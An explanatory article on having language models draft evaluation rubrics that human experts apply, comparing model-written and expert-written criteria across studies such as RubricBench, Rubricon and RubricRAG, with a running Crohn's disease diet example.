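# Model-proposed evaluation criteria applied by human experts in reviewing AI outputs

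## What it means for a model to propose criteria and an expert to apply them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, write long free-form text such as diet plans, clinical notes and feedback on a student's algebra. This kind of text has no answer key, so someone has to judge it, and in a specialised field that person usually needs professional training. People who evaluate AI systems have borrowed a method from teachers, who mark essays against a written list of criteria. Some evaluators now ask a language model to draft the list, and a human expert then reads the output and decides whether it meets the criteria.

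A model's list of criteria can shape an expert's verdict before anyone reads the output, because the expert may not consider a question that the list leaves out. This influence can be easy to miss because the expert still makes the final judgment.

### Terms and a running example

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) gave five registered dietitians, five lay people and five language models the same scenario and asked each for standards that a good answer should meet. In the scenario, a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the digestive tract, has frequent flare-ups. She asks a chatbot which foods to eat more of, which to avoid, and what benefits to look for if she follows the advice. A dietitian then reviews the chatbot's answers.

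One model proposed that the response should offer "clear, actionable dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease". This mostly restates the request, and almost any competent answer would meet it. One dietitian wanted the answer to state a fluid target in ounces equal to half the woman's body weight in pounds. This criterion covers something the woman never asked about and can be checked with simple arithmetic, though another dietitian might reject the formula. These examples are fairly typical of the study, in which the models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the prompt.

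Each of these is a *criterion*, meaning one stated standard for judging an output. Another would be "Names foods to avoid during a flare-up". A *rubric* is a set of criteria with a rule for scoring each one and, often, a rule for combining the scores. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the term to educational measurement. They require a rubric to put its criteria into words, organise them, keep them independent of one another, and let different people check each one and get the same result. They also distinguish analytic rubrics, which give a graded score to each dimension of quality, from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. In an *overall judgement*, the reviewer reads the whole output and gives a single verdict on it, without using a rubric or separate criteria.

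The rule for combining scores is usually simple. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, take a weighted average:

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here sᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the output satisfies criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's importance. For example, a rubric for the Crohn's answer might give weight 3 to naming foods to avoid, weight 2 to the fluid target and weight 1 to plain wording. An answer that fully meets the first and third criteria but never mentions fluids scores 100 × 4/6, or about 67. Without the fluid criterion, the same answer scores 100, even though the reviewers made no mistake in either case.

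The *proposing model* suggests the criteria, and the *judged model* writes the outputs under review. They can be the same system. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, three of the five proposing models had also written the answers that participants reviewed. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, warns of "self-enhancement bias" when evaluators use AI-generated criteria, meaning that a model acting as judge rewards a style close to its own. Using a human scorer removes the model judge, but a model that tends to leave fluids out of its answers may still leave them out of its criteria.

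### Who writes and who applies

Shah and colleagues distinguish writing a rubric from using it to score outputs. An expert or a model can do either task, which gives four arrangements.

In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialist physicians rated AI consultations on scales adapted partly from a practical examination of clinical skills. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria and a model applies them, according to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026). Shah and colleagues also relied mainly on physician-written criteria and a model grader to test Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded medical visits into chart entries. They tried automating both steps as well, with OpenAI's o3 writing one rubric per case and a model scoring the notes.

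In the remaining arrangement, the model writes the criteria and a human applies them. *RubricBench* (2026) reports a small experiment close to this, in which two people picked the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Their experience was in evaluating language technology, so they were not specialists in the way a dietitian is.

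| | An expert applies the criteria | A model applies the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **An expert writes the criteria** | Physicians rating consultations in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* | HealthBench; the main method of Shah and colleagues |
| **A model writes the criteria** | The dietitian scoring answers against a model's list; nearest test in *RubricBench* | The o3 rubrics of Shah and colleagues |

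Real projects blur the boundaries between these cells. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study could start from a blank page or from a starter rubric filled in from the case, and the result counts as clinician-authored either way. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each candidate criterion, which is kept if at least two approve it. Checking criteria this way is a different task from applying them to an output, and experts who do the first well may not do the second well.

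Shah and colleagues call the model-author, expert-scorer cell inefficient because it uses expensive expert time on scoring, which they regard as less valuable than authorship. This seems right for their purposes. They wanted to rescore every new version of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, and the study produced more than 216,000 scored pairs of note and rubric, which clinicians could not have scored by hand.

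But the argument assumes that a model can be trusted to do the scoring and that there are a great many outputs to score. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but no more with humans, so consensus among automatic scorers is weak evidence that their verdict is right. And a clinic deciding whether to offer a dietary chatbot might have only forty answers to check, once, and might want a dietitian to vouch for the result. The dietitian will read those answers anyway, so the only remaining choice is who drafts the criteria. Part of the objection still holds, however. If an expert's scarcest contribution is knowing what matters in a given case, this arrangement gives that work to the model.

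### Why reviewers use it

The most obvious reason to have a model propose criteria is that writing them takes experts a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, which is nearly ten criteria per dialogue and about 185 per physician. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Criteria written for one question also don't always carry over to the next. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has 2,500 cases with 30 expert-defined criteria each, and about 42% of the criteria belong to a single case.

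Shah and colleagues report that a clinician's rubric took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50, against $0.02 for one from o3. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. Each clinician's rubric had to pass a test in which its author's favorite note outscored their least favorite in all three scoring runs. Only a little over half of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created passed. The researchers did not test any model-written rubrics this way, so the thousandfold gap compares tested rubrics with untested ones. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, also paid for the study. The saving applies only to writing the rubric, since an expert who applies it still has to read the output.

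A more realistic figure would include the expert's time for correcting the draft. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents an automatic method for writing and refining rubrics, recommends that human experts always review the results, but still expects large savings over writing rubrics from scratch. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians spent 632.2 hours revising draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, or about 5.4 minutes per rubric. The dollar figures are hard to compare with those in the Hyperscribe study, because one project paid $24 an hour and the other assumed $100, and the tasks differed. Still, the gap between 5 minutes and 18 is much smaller than the gap between two cents and thirty dollars, and it is probably closer to what a careful project would save.

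Separate criteria also make experts' verdicts easier to compare. Physicians in *ClinAlign* judged pairs of answers, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of them. (Three people choosing at random would agree on 25%.) When overall judgements split two to one, the votes don't show what the disagreement was about. Two dietitians who both mark down the Crohn's answer may have different complaints, one about fluids and the other about fibre, and separate criteria would show this. The eight data scientists and engineers interviewed for *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) wanted results broken down in this way and were not satisfied with a single win rate for each model.

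Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same list of criteria. Shah and colleagues cite an emergency-department study in which reviewers scored clinical notes on a standard nine-item instrument and agreed hardly more than chance would predict. They attribute this to generic items meaning different things in different clinical settings. *Xpertbench* criticizes criteria such as "helpfulness" and "coherence" on similar grounds. If this is right, reviewers need criteria written for the particular case, which take experts the most time to write. A model that can draft a new list for every question is therefore appealing.

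Long outputs add to the burden of review. A clinician reviewing a Hyperscribe note has to compare it with the patient's chart and a transcript, and transcripts in that dataset were up to 9,402 words long. A list of criteria lets the reviewer check for one thing at a time. Shah and colleagues assume that such review takes mental effort but do not measure it, so the benefit is only plausible.

Developers now also use criteria to train models, as Chen and colleagues document. The model produces answers, a scorer grades them against the rubric, and training pushes the model towards answers that score higher. A bad criterion does more harm here than in a one-off review, where it spoils a single verdict, because the model learns to satisfy it. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains medical models in this way, therefore had two experts check whether *rewarding* each criterion would be medically correct,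 safe and not misleading, which is a stricter test than whether the criterion is relevant. For instance, rewarding a chatbot for giving a fluid target could teach it to recite one to patients whose doctors have told them to limit fluids.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested whether editing existing answers to pass or fail chosen criteria in one rubric also changed their scores on another. Edits that lowered an answer's score on the generated rubric usually lowered its score on the expert rubric too, but edits that raised the first score barely raised the second. The same pattern held when the edits followed the expert rubric and the answers were scored on the generated one. Training improves answers by whichever rubric supplies the reward, so these results suggest that a model trained on one rubric may improve little by the other, although the experiment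 edited finished answers and did not train a model.

### An answer, a critique and a criterion

Besides listing criteria, a model can help the dietitian by supplying answers or critiques, and the differences matter for reading the evidence. An *answer* is a conclusion, such as that the advice is good or that the second chatbot beats the first. EvaluLLM, the tool that Pan and colleagues tested, supplies answers. A model compares pairs of outputs, picks a winner and gives its reasons, and users can make their own choices blind and see how often they match. A *critique* is a claim that the output has a flaw, such as "this advice recommends raw vegetables without any warning about flare-ups". A *criterion* is something for her to check, with no suggestion of what she will find.

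A model can give a reviewer an answer, a critique or a criterion, and each leaves her a different amount of work. She could copy an answer without opening the output. A critique makes a claim that she can check against the text, though it may draw her attention to the alleged flaw and away from others. A criterion gives her nothing to copy because it makes no claim about the output. It does claim that something is important, which is harder to check because she can't refute it from the text under review.

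The line between a criterion and a verdict is not always clear. In another scenario used by Szymanski and colleagues, about a breakfast cereal, a model that had already seen the outputs proposed that a response should identify the cereal's high sugar content as a problem for managing blood sugar. This is phrased as a criterion, but a reviewer who accepts it also accepts a verdict on the cereal. Much of the experimental work on how machine suggestions sway human judgement deals with answers and critiques, so its results can be applied to criteria only by inference. An expert who adopts a machine's wrong diagnosis might still notice that a checklist is missing an item.

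### Two claims

Supporters of the arrangement claim that it makes explicit an expert's tacit judgement, the ability to tell good work from bad without being able to state all the grounds. One practitioner whom Pan and colleagues interviewed, asked to set criteria for news headlines, found it hard to work out "what it means for a title to be good". A proposed list gives such a person something to react to. The dietitian may read "tailored to a 25-year-old woman", find it too vague, and realise that she always checks fluids. Even if she finds the list reasonable, the claim holds only if the criteria she ends up with account for the verdicts she would have given without any list.

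The competing claim is that the arrangement lets the model direct the reviewer's attention. On this view, the dietitian scores each line honestly but never considers fluids, because no line mentions them. Her scores may be accurate on every criterion and agree closely with a colleague's, so measures of accuracy and agreement would not reveal the omission. Both claims can be true, of different reviewers or of one reviewer on different days. To determine which applies, a researcher would have to know what the dietitian would have noticed without the list.

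## How a language model produces the criteria

The criteria a model proposes depend largely on the material it is given. This includes at least the task itself, and may also include sample outputs, reference material, experts' comments, or a record of which outputs people preferred. Chen and colleagues classify finished criteria similarly, by whether they are based on the task, on how models have behaved, or on outside knowledge such as legal statutes. Most experiments on these methods test the proposed criteria by having a second model apply them, so they measure how well the criteria work for automatic scoring and give only indirect evidence of how useful they would be to an expert such as a dietitian.

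### The task alone

The simplest method is to show the model the task and ask for a checklist. *RubricBench* reproduces such a prompt in its appendix. The model must break the user's instruction into explicit requirements (such as a number of items), implicit ones (such as answering every part of the question), stylistic ones, and negative ones (things to avoid), then sort them into four levels of importance. Hard constraints are pass-or-fail, and an answer that breaks one has not followed the instruction. Core criteria cover whether the answer does its main job, optional criteria cover style, and pitfalls list what the answer must not do. The result is a list of yes-or-no checks with no numerical weights.

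In the prompt's worked example, a user wants exactly five bullet points on the benefits of hydration. The example lists "Exactly five points" as a hard constraint. It also lists "Fewer or more than 5 points" as a pitfall, because the prompt defines pitfalls as the inverse of the essential criteria. A reviewer who counted failed checks would penalise an answer with six points twice for one mistake.

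The typical failure is that the model takes the request at face value. One user in *RubricBench* asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human annotators wanted the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and an answer that asked for the rate failed. Another user wanted Java code that would convert every possible database query from one format to another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so, while the model's rubric required particular programming libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. In both cases the most important criterion contradicts an assumption in the request, so splitting the request into parts is unlikely to produce it.

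A model can also get the scoring wrong. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) prompted Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write criteria with positive points for good behaviour and negative points for bad. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The model gave negative points to five of its ten criteria for this question, but all five described things that a good answer does, such as not downplaying the urgency. The paper's scoring rule adds up the points of every criterion that an answer satisfies, so an answer that did everything on this list would gain 17 points, lose 17, and score zero.

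Reversed signs may be a common mistake, although Dhole and Agichtein do not discuss it. Across 300 health questions, answers written by physicians averaged slightly below zero on the model-written rubrics and 0.37 on the physicians' own rubrics. A physician scoring by hand would probably notice the reversed signs and correct them.

### Sample outputs

A developer can also show the model some answers to the question. For its first drafts, *Rubricon* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the task and several sample answers, and warns it that the samples are not ideal and that the rubric must also work for future answers. The model returns a list of pass-or-fail criteria, each with a reason, a category such as safety or style, and a label of critical (5 points), major (3 points) or minor (1 point).

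Sample outputs give the model examples of real answers to the question, including mistakes it might not have predicted, but the criteria then tend to describe what those outputs already contain. The criterion about a cereal's sugar content in the study by Szymanski and colleagues came from a model that had been given the answers. *Rubricon* gives another likely case, a rubric for a question about whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available in a Nigerian village. One criterion checks that any answer that mentions lidocaine's status as an essential medicine describes that status correctly. The question doesn't mention essential medicines, so the criterion may well have come from the sample answers. These two cases don't show how often this happens.

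Omissions are a more serious problem because the samples don't reveal them. If none of the sample answers to the Crohn's question mentions fluids, nothing in the samples prompts the model to write a criterion about fluids. *RubricBench* avoided this kind of influence on its human annotators by having them write criteria before seeing any answers.

It isn't clear that sample outputs improve the criteria overall. *Rubricon* tested a rubric generator that normally works from the task alone, with and without sample answers. It measured the rank correlation between how the generated rubrics and expert rubrics ranked answers (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). With the samples, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.30 on 80 consumer tasks but fell from 0.36 to 0.27 on 28 professional tasks. With so few tasks, both changes could be noise.

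### Reference material and earlier rubrics

Reference material might be a clinical guideline, an expert's own answer, or a set of rubrics for similar questions. RubricRAG, the method that Dhole and Agichtein propose, uses rubrics that physicians have already written for a store of health questions. A search model converts a new question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the 20 stored questions whose lists are closest. The rubric-writing model then reads those questions with their rubrics, followed by the new question, and writes a rubric in the same form.

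Dhole and Agichtein compared this with four alternatives on 300 questions from HealthBench. They gave the model no examples (zero-shot), gave it random examples (few-shot), fine-tuned it on the physicians' rubrics, or trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that included resemblance to those rubrics. Another model rated how closely the generated criteria matched the physicians' in meaning. Dhole and Agichtein also scored physician-written answers with both the generated and the physicians' rubrics, and measured how similarly the two rubrics ranked the answers.

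| How the model wrote the rubric | Similarity in meaning to the physicians' rubric (0 to 1) | Rank correlation of the resulting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Few-shot, random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| RubricRAG, reasoning first | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| RubricRAG, no reasoning | 0.567 | 0.545 |

RubricRAG came first on both measures, but searching for similar questions probably helped less than the table suggests. Dhole and Agichtein's setup let the model reason before writing the rubric by default, and this seems to include the few-shot condition, which used random examples. That condition scored only 0.010 lower on similarity and 0.029 lower on correlation than the version of RubricRAG that also reasoned first. Much of the rest of RubricRAG's lead came from switching the reasoning off. Compared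 with zero-shot prompting, fine-tuning brought the model's wording closer to the physicians' but moved its meaning further away.

RubricRAG tends to write several criteria for the same thing. Its rubric for the woman in labour awards 10 points for advising emergency help and transfer to a better-equipped hospital, awards another 10 for saying that complications require such a transfer, and subtracts 10 if the answer fails to emphasise it. One omission can shift the score by 30 points, when all the positive criteria total 57. The physicians' own rubric for this question also counts transfer several times, so the model may have copied this repetition from its examples.

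The method also needs a store of expert rubrics, which a new field won't have. Even where one exists, the examples may not help. *Rubricon* gave GPT-5.1 expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset and found no improvement, perhaps because the tasks differed too much, or because the long prompt already covered what the model could learn from the examples. If the second explanation is right, retrieved rubrics are most useful to weaker models with shorter prompts.

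*Rubricon* tried turning the differences between a sample answer and an expert's answer into criteria, and found that the model treated the expert's incidental choices as requirements. For example, if a dietitian's answer suggested white rice, an equally good answer that suggested potatoes could lose points.

### Experts' interviews and comments

Experts may find it easier to say what is wrong with a particular output than to list their standards in advance. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri use such comments to evaluate workplace training material that an AI system writes at Amazon. They first interview learning designers, who plan such courses, and collect the designers' comments on earlier material. Ideally a comment identifies a fault, explains it and suggests a rewrite. The interviews and comments yield themes, such as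 whether scenarios are realistic, and these are then ranked by importance and by how easy they seem to measure.

For each theme, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 builds a criterion in four separate steps. It first writes an operational definition, which restates the theme as something a reviewer can observe. It then writes a scoring scale, collects examples of work at different levels, and sets a standard for checking whether the criterion works.

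One theme was that content should "clearly support the learning objectives". The model's definition compares levels of thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering facts up to creating something new. A course scores badly if it promises that learners will analyse trade-offs but its quiz only tests recall. A reviewer can check for this mismatch, and it is probably a real fault. But the definition is much narrower than the original theme, since a course could match the thinking level of every objective and still teach the wrong material. It also explicitly excludes the progression of the content and the general quality of the teaching.

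This narrowing is the main risk of the method, because the criterion keeps the expert's label after its meaning has changed. The model can also make simpler mistakes. The finished criterion contains two scoring scales (1 to 5 and 0 to 3), and a reviewer would have to know which to use.

Choma and colleagues try to catch such problems through calibration. A model judge and the experts separately score the same material, and the experts don't see the model's scores. The team then looks for patterns in the disagreements and examines the experts' reasons. It revises the definitions, scales or examples and repeats the scoring until agreement is high enough. The required level depends on how closely the experts agree with one another.

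The first round covered 13 pieces of content and 60 expert ratings. The model's scores correlated weakly with the experts' (0.31) and were slightly higher. Choma and colleagues report no second round, so it isn't known whether the revisions help. The weak correlation could reflect bad criteria or a bad model judge. If experts did the scoring, calibration would need a different comparison, perhaps between a dietitian's scores on the criteria and her overall judgement of the same answers.

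### Past preferences

Sometimes an organisation has only a record of which of two outputs its experts preferred, without their comments. A model can read these pairs, with the preferred output marked, and propose a rule that would explain the choices. For example, in OpenRubrics, a method that *Rubricon* summarises, a model sees a task with answers in order of preference and writes both hard rules and broader principles. The method keeps the examples that are consistent with the recorded preferences and uses them to train a rubric-writing model, which can then write a rubric from the task alone.

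A rule can predict an expert's choices without being the reason for them. Suppose a dietitian prefers six answers to the Crohn's question because each separates advice for a flare-up from advice for calmer periods. If those six answers are also longer, "gives more detail" predicts her choices equally well, and her recorded preferences can't be used to tell which rule is right. The detail rule would later reward a long answer that doesn't separate the two kinds of advice. Finding the right rule would require pairs in which a short answer separates them and a long one doesn't.

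*RubricBench* includes pairs like this, in which the rejected answer may be at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. Three reward models, which learn to score answers directly from preference data, chose the preferred answer 47% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so these results don't show how often inferred rules fail on ordinary data. Explicit criteria didn't necessarily help. Google's Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred answer 56.8% of the time with Auto-Rubric, a tool that extracts general criteria for predicting preferences, and 56.4% of the time with no rubric.

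### Three lists for the Crohn's question

The lists below are invented to show how the input could change the criteria for the Crohn's question, and are not dietary advice. The second column shows criteria the model might write after seeing two answers that both recommended a food diary and oily fish. The third shows criteria it might write if given a dietitian's complaint that earlier answers ignored fluids and gave the same advice for flare-ups and calmer periods.

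| Task alone | Task and sample outputs | Dietitian's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Names foods to eat more of | Recommends keeping a food diary | Gives a daily fluid target |
| Names foods to avoid | Suggests oily fish as a source of omega-3 fats | Separates advice for a flare-up from advice for calmer periods |
| Describes benefits to look for | Names foods to avoid | Explains when to return to a normal diet |

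Anyone who had read the question could have written the first list. The second is more specific, but it could penalise a good answer for leaving out the food diary, and it doesn't mention fluids because the sample answers didn't. Only the third includes fluids, but it doesn't require the answer to name foods to avoid, because the earlier answers did this well and the dietitian had no reason to complain about it. A list built from complaints can therefore miss basic standards that a new chatbot might fail to meet. Combining the first and third lists would fix this but make the list longer.

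### Refining the list

A model's first draft of the criteria usually needs editing. Some criteria combine several requirements, some repeat each other, and some are so easy that every output passes. Each of these faults causes trouble for both human and automatic reviewers.

A compound criterion combines several requirements, so a reviewer has no correct answer for an output that meets only some of them. An example is "Names foods to avoid and gives a fluid target". Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which *Rubricon* uses as a comparison, repeatedly breaks broad criteria into narrower ones. *Rubricon* instead instructs the model to write criteria that each test one requirement, but this doesn't always work. One criterion in its lidocaine rubric requires an answer both to distinguish skin creams from injections and to say that stitches need a trained provider.

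Duplicate criteria are hard to remove. *Rubricon* tried using several model calls to flag them. Removing every criterion that any call flagged also removed distinct ones, while removing only those that all the calls flagged left duplicates in place. The finished method has no separate merging step. A dietitian might be better at removing duplicates, because she can tell when two similar criteria would catch different mistakes.

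To find criteria that don't separate good answers from bad ones, *Rubricon* compares a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's. It calculates the difference between the two pass rates:

edge = share of stronger-model answers that pass − share of weaker-model answers that pass

For example, if a fluid criterion passes four of five stronger answers and one of three weaker ones, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A criterion that every answer passes has an edge of zero. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing, provided that the stronger model wrote the better answers. *Rubricon* states that this can't be guaranteed.

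The full procedure starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in four steps:

- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It lists what the user literally asked for, with a quotation from the request to support each item, and adds anything the rubric misses.
- A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still passes every criterion. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the faults, and these become new criteria.
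- A model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and a reviewer model looks for anything important that is still missing.

Finally, *Rubricon* removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that a model flags as one a weak or evasive answer could pass. In the first round, additions raised the average rubric from 20.6 criteria to 31.0, and removals then cut it to 26.7. A second round brought the rubrics' rankings somewhat closer to those from expert rubrics.

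Removing criteria matters because a single added one can reverse a verdict. One HealthBench user described a friend with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that it could be. The physicians' rubric scored Claude's answer higher, and so did *Rubricon*'s first draft. An added criterion against stating the diagnosis with certainty helped reverse that order, and the removal step then restored the original order.

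*Rubricon* also dropped a criterion from the same rubric that the answer must not reassure the user that the situation is safe to manage at home. It argues that future answers are unlikely to contain flaws that none of the samples had, and that nobody can list every possible mistake. Dropping the criterion is reasonable for ranking models, since a criterion that every answer passes doesn't change the order. But a clinic wants to know whether its chatbot ever makes a dangerous mistake, so it has good reason to keep checks that almost every answer passes.

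Refinement can also remove the criteria that most need an expert, or keep them from being proposed. *Rubricon* excludes subjective or complex criteria that a simple model can't grade reliably, but a dietitian might easily judge whether advice is realistic for someone in the middle of a flare-up. It also instructs its reviewer models not to flag optional advice that the user didn't ask for and that wouldn't change the answer. The woman with Crohn's disease never asked about fluids, so a reviewer model following those instructions could leave them out again.

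## How model-proposed criteria differ from those experts write

Refining a list can split a compound criterion or remove a duplicate, but it doesn't show what an expert would have asked for instead. To find out, researchers have given models and people the same tasks and compared the criteria they wrote. These comparisons cover proposed criteria rather than proposed answers, and in the larger ones a model again applies the criteria.

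### The same tasks for experts, lay people and models

Szymanski and colleagues ran their study in two fields, nutrition and mathematics. Besides the dietitians and lay people who wrote criteria for the Crohn's question, they recruited five mathematics teachers and five people who had once sought help from a tutor or teaching assistant. The dietitians had 12 years of experience on average and the teachers had eight. Each person worked on three scenarios in one field. Besides the Crohn's question, the nutrition scenarios were about whether a sugary breakfast cereal suits someone managing their blood sugar and which diets would help a 230-pound man lose weight. In mathematics, one student wanted a hint for an equation with fractions, another wanted feedback on a wrong solution, and a third wanted help with the quadratic formula.

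For each scenario, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three chatbot answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5) went through the same two steps. Three researchers then sorted all the criteria by topic.

The examples below are slightly reworded.

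| Scenario | An expert's criterion | A model's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommends cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Assesses the cereal's added sugars and their potential impact in detail |
| Weight loss | Leaves out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diet plans |
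| Quadratic formula | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | States the quadratic formula correctly |

A reviewer can check the dietitian's sugar limit against a food label in seconds, while the model's version requires her to decide what counts as a detailed assessment. This is less of a problem for a dietitian, who can use her training to interpret "harmful or unsustainable diet plans", than for a lay reviewer, who can't. But two dietitians might still disagree about intermittent fasting, and their scores on this criterion wouldn't show that fasting was the reason.

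The dietitians and the models differed less in the topics they raised. Before seeing any outputs, both wrote an average of 0.6 criteria about hydration across the three scenarios, and they wrote nearly the same number about personalising the advice (2.2 for the dietitians and 2.4 for the models). So a model may well mention fluids in its list for the Crohn's question, but it is less likely to specify how much the woman should drink.

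The models wrote no nutrition criteria that called for follow-up questions, either before or after seeing outputs. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 before seeing outputs. They wanted the chatbot to ask about matters such as a person's dietary history and preferences, because correct advice can fail if it ignores them. In mathematics, the teachers averaged 0.8 criteria about questioning the student, and the models wrote none until they had seen outputs. In nutrition, the models wrote more about factual content, with 10.0 criteria on dietary information against the dietitians' 5.0. Each group had five authors, so a gap of 0.4 amounts to only two criteria, and only the larger differences deserve much weight.

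Experts' criteria can also be wrong, and a wrong criterion does more damage when it is specific. In the feedback scenario, two cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student wrote 40t = 60t and concluded that they meet after two-thirds of an hour. One teacher's criterion was that the AI's answer should tell the student that they had divided instead of subtracting. But subtracting gives t = 0, when neither car has moved. The student's mistake was the equation. The two distances should add up to 120 miles, so 40t + 60t = 120 and t = 1.2 hours. The teacher may have covered the equation in another criterion, but an answer could meet this one and leave the student with the wrong equation.

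### After seeing the outputs

The experts looked for faults in the outputs. One answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling (alternating between high and low carbohydrate intake), so a dietitian wrote a criterion that ruled out both. None of the models flagged these diets. Another dietitian wanted the chatbot to call added sugar "high", not "likely high", once it passed 20% of the daily value. Lay people also reacted to gaps, but mostly in explanation, such as a missing calorie threshold.

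The models mostly turned the content of the outputs they had just read into requirements. Their new or revised criteria included an average of 8.2 on how to manage a diet but only 0.2 on whether the diet was safe, compared with 2.0 on safety from the dietitians at this stage. A model that uses the outputs to decide what an answer should include will tend to write criteria that reward their mistakes.

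Szymanski and colleagues found two cases in which a model and an expert proposed opposite criteria. After reading the nutrition outputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed that the answer explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid that term. In mathematics, GPT-4o proposed that the response break down the next steps, while a teacher wanted it to stop after the first hint and wait for the student to complete that step.

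The teacher has the better case on the hints, because the student had asked for help but not the answer. Whether to mention the glycemic index is harder to settle, because some people managing their blood sugar would find the term useful. Experts also disagreed with one another. One teacher didn't want the response to explain what the discriminant does (the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many solutions there are), but another wanted its implications included. One expert's disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a proposed criterion is wrong.

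All the groups also came to value features that the outputs happened to have. Researchers call this kind of change in a reviewer's standards *criteria drift*. For example, one answer opened by saying that the product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to open with that verdict. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or readability before seeing outputs, but averaged 1.4 and 4.2 respectively afterwards. Some of this change is probably useful learning, since people often recognise a clear layout more easily than they can describe one. But everyone had read the same three answers, so their agreement after seeing the outputs isn't independent support for a criterion.

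The study has several limits besides its size. Its models date from 2024 and received one short instruction to write one-sentence true-or-false statements, while an interviewer asked the human participants what specific information the answer should contain. A fuller prompt might have narrowed the gap in detail. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether either group's criteria led to better verdicts.

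### Coverage and surplus

*RubricBench* makes the comparison on a much larger scale, with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests from general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Each pair comes from an existing dataset that records which answer people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only criteria they agreed on and removing any that were subjective or inessential. Most of the final lists contain four to six yes-or-no checks. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, so the reference lists reflect informed human judgement more than specialist training like a dietitian's.

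*RubricBench* then measures two things. *Coverage*, which it calls recall, is the share of the reference criteria that at least one proposed criterion matches. The *surplus rate* is the share of proposed criteria that match nothing in the reference list:

coverage = matched reference criteria / all reference criteria

surplus rate = unmatched proposed criteria / all proposed criteria

Suppose the reference list for a question has five criteria and a model proposes 13. If three of the model's criteria match two of the reference criteria, coverage is 2/5, or 40%. The model's other ten criteria are surplus, so the surplus rate is 10/13, or 77%. These figures are invented but close to the real averages for Auto-Rubric, one of the five generators tested.

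| Generator | Average number of criteria | Coverage | Surplus rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The three longer lists covered more of the reference criteria than the two shorter ones, but still missed about half. *RubricBench* suggests that CheckEval did best because it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. If so, OpenRubrics' 47.5% is the best result for a list that a model wrote without such help.

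The low coverage greatly affected verdicts. *RubricBench* asked seven models to pick the better answer in each pair, using their own criteria and then the human criteria. Accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human criteria. GPT-5.1, for example, chose correctly 51.5% of the time with no criteria, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human ones. The models' own criteria usually added only a few points compared with using none, although DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19.

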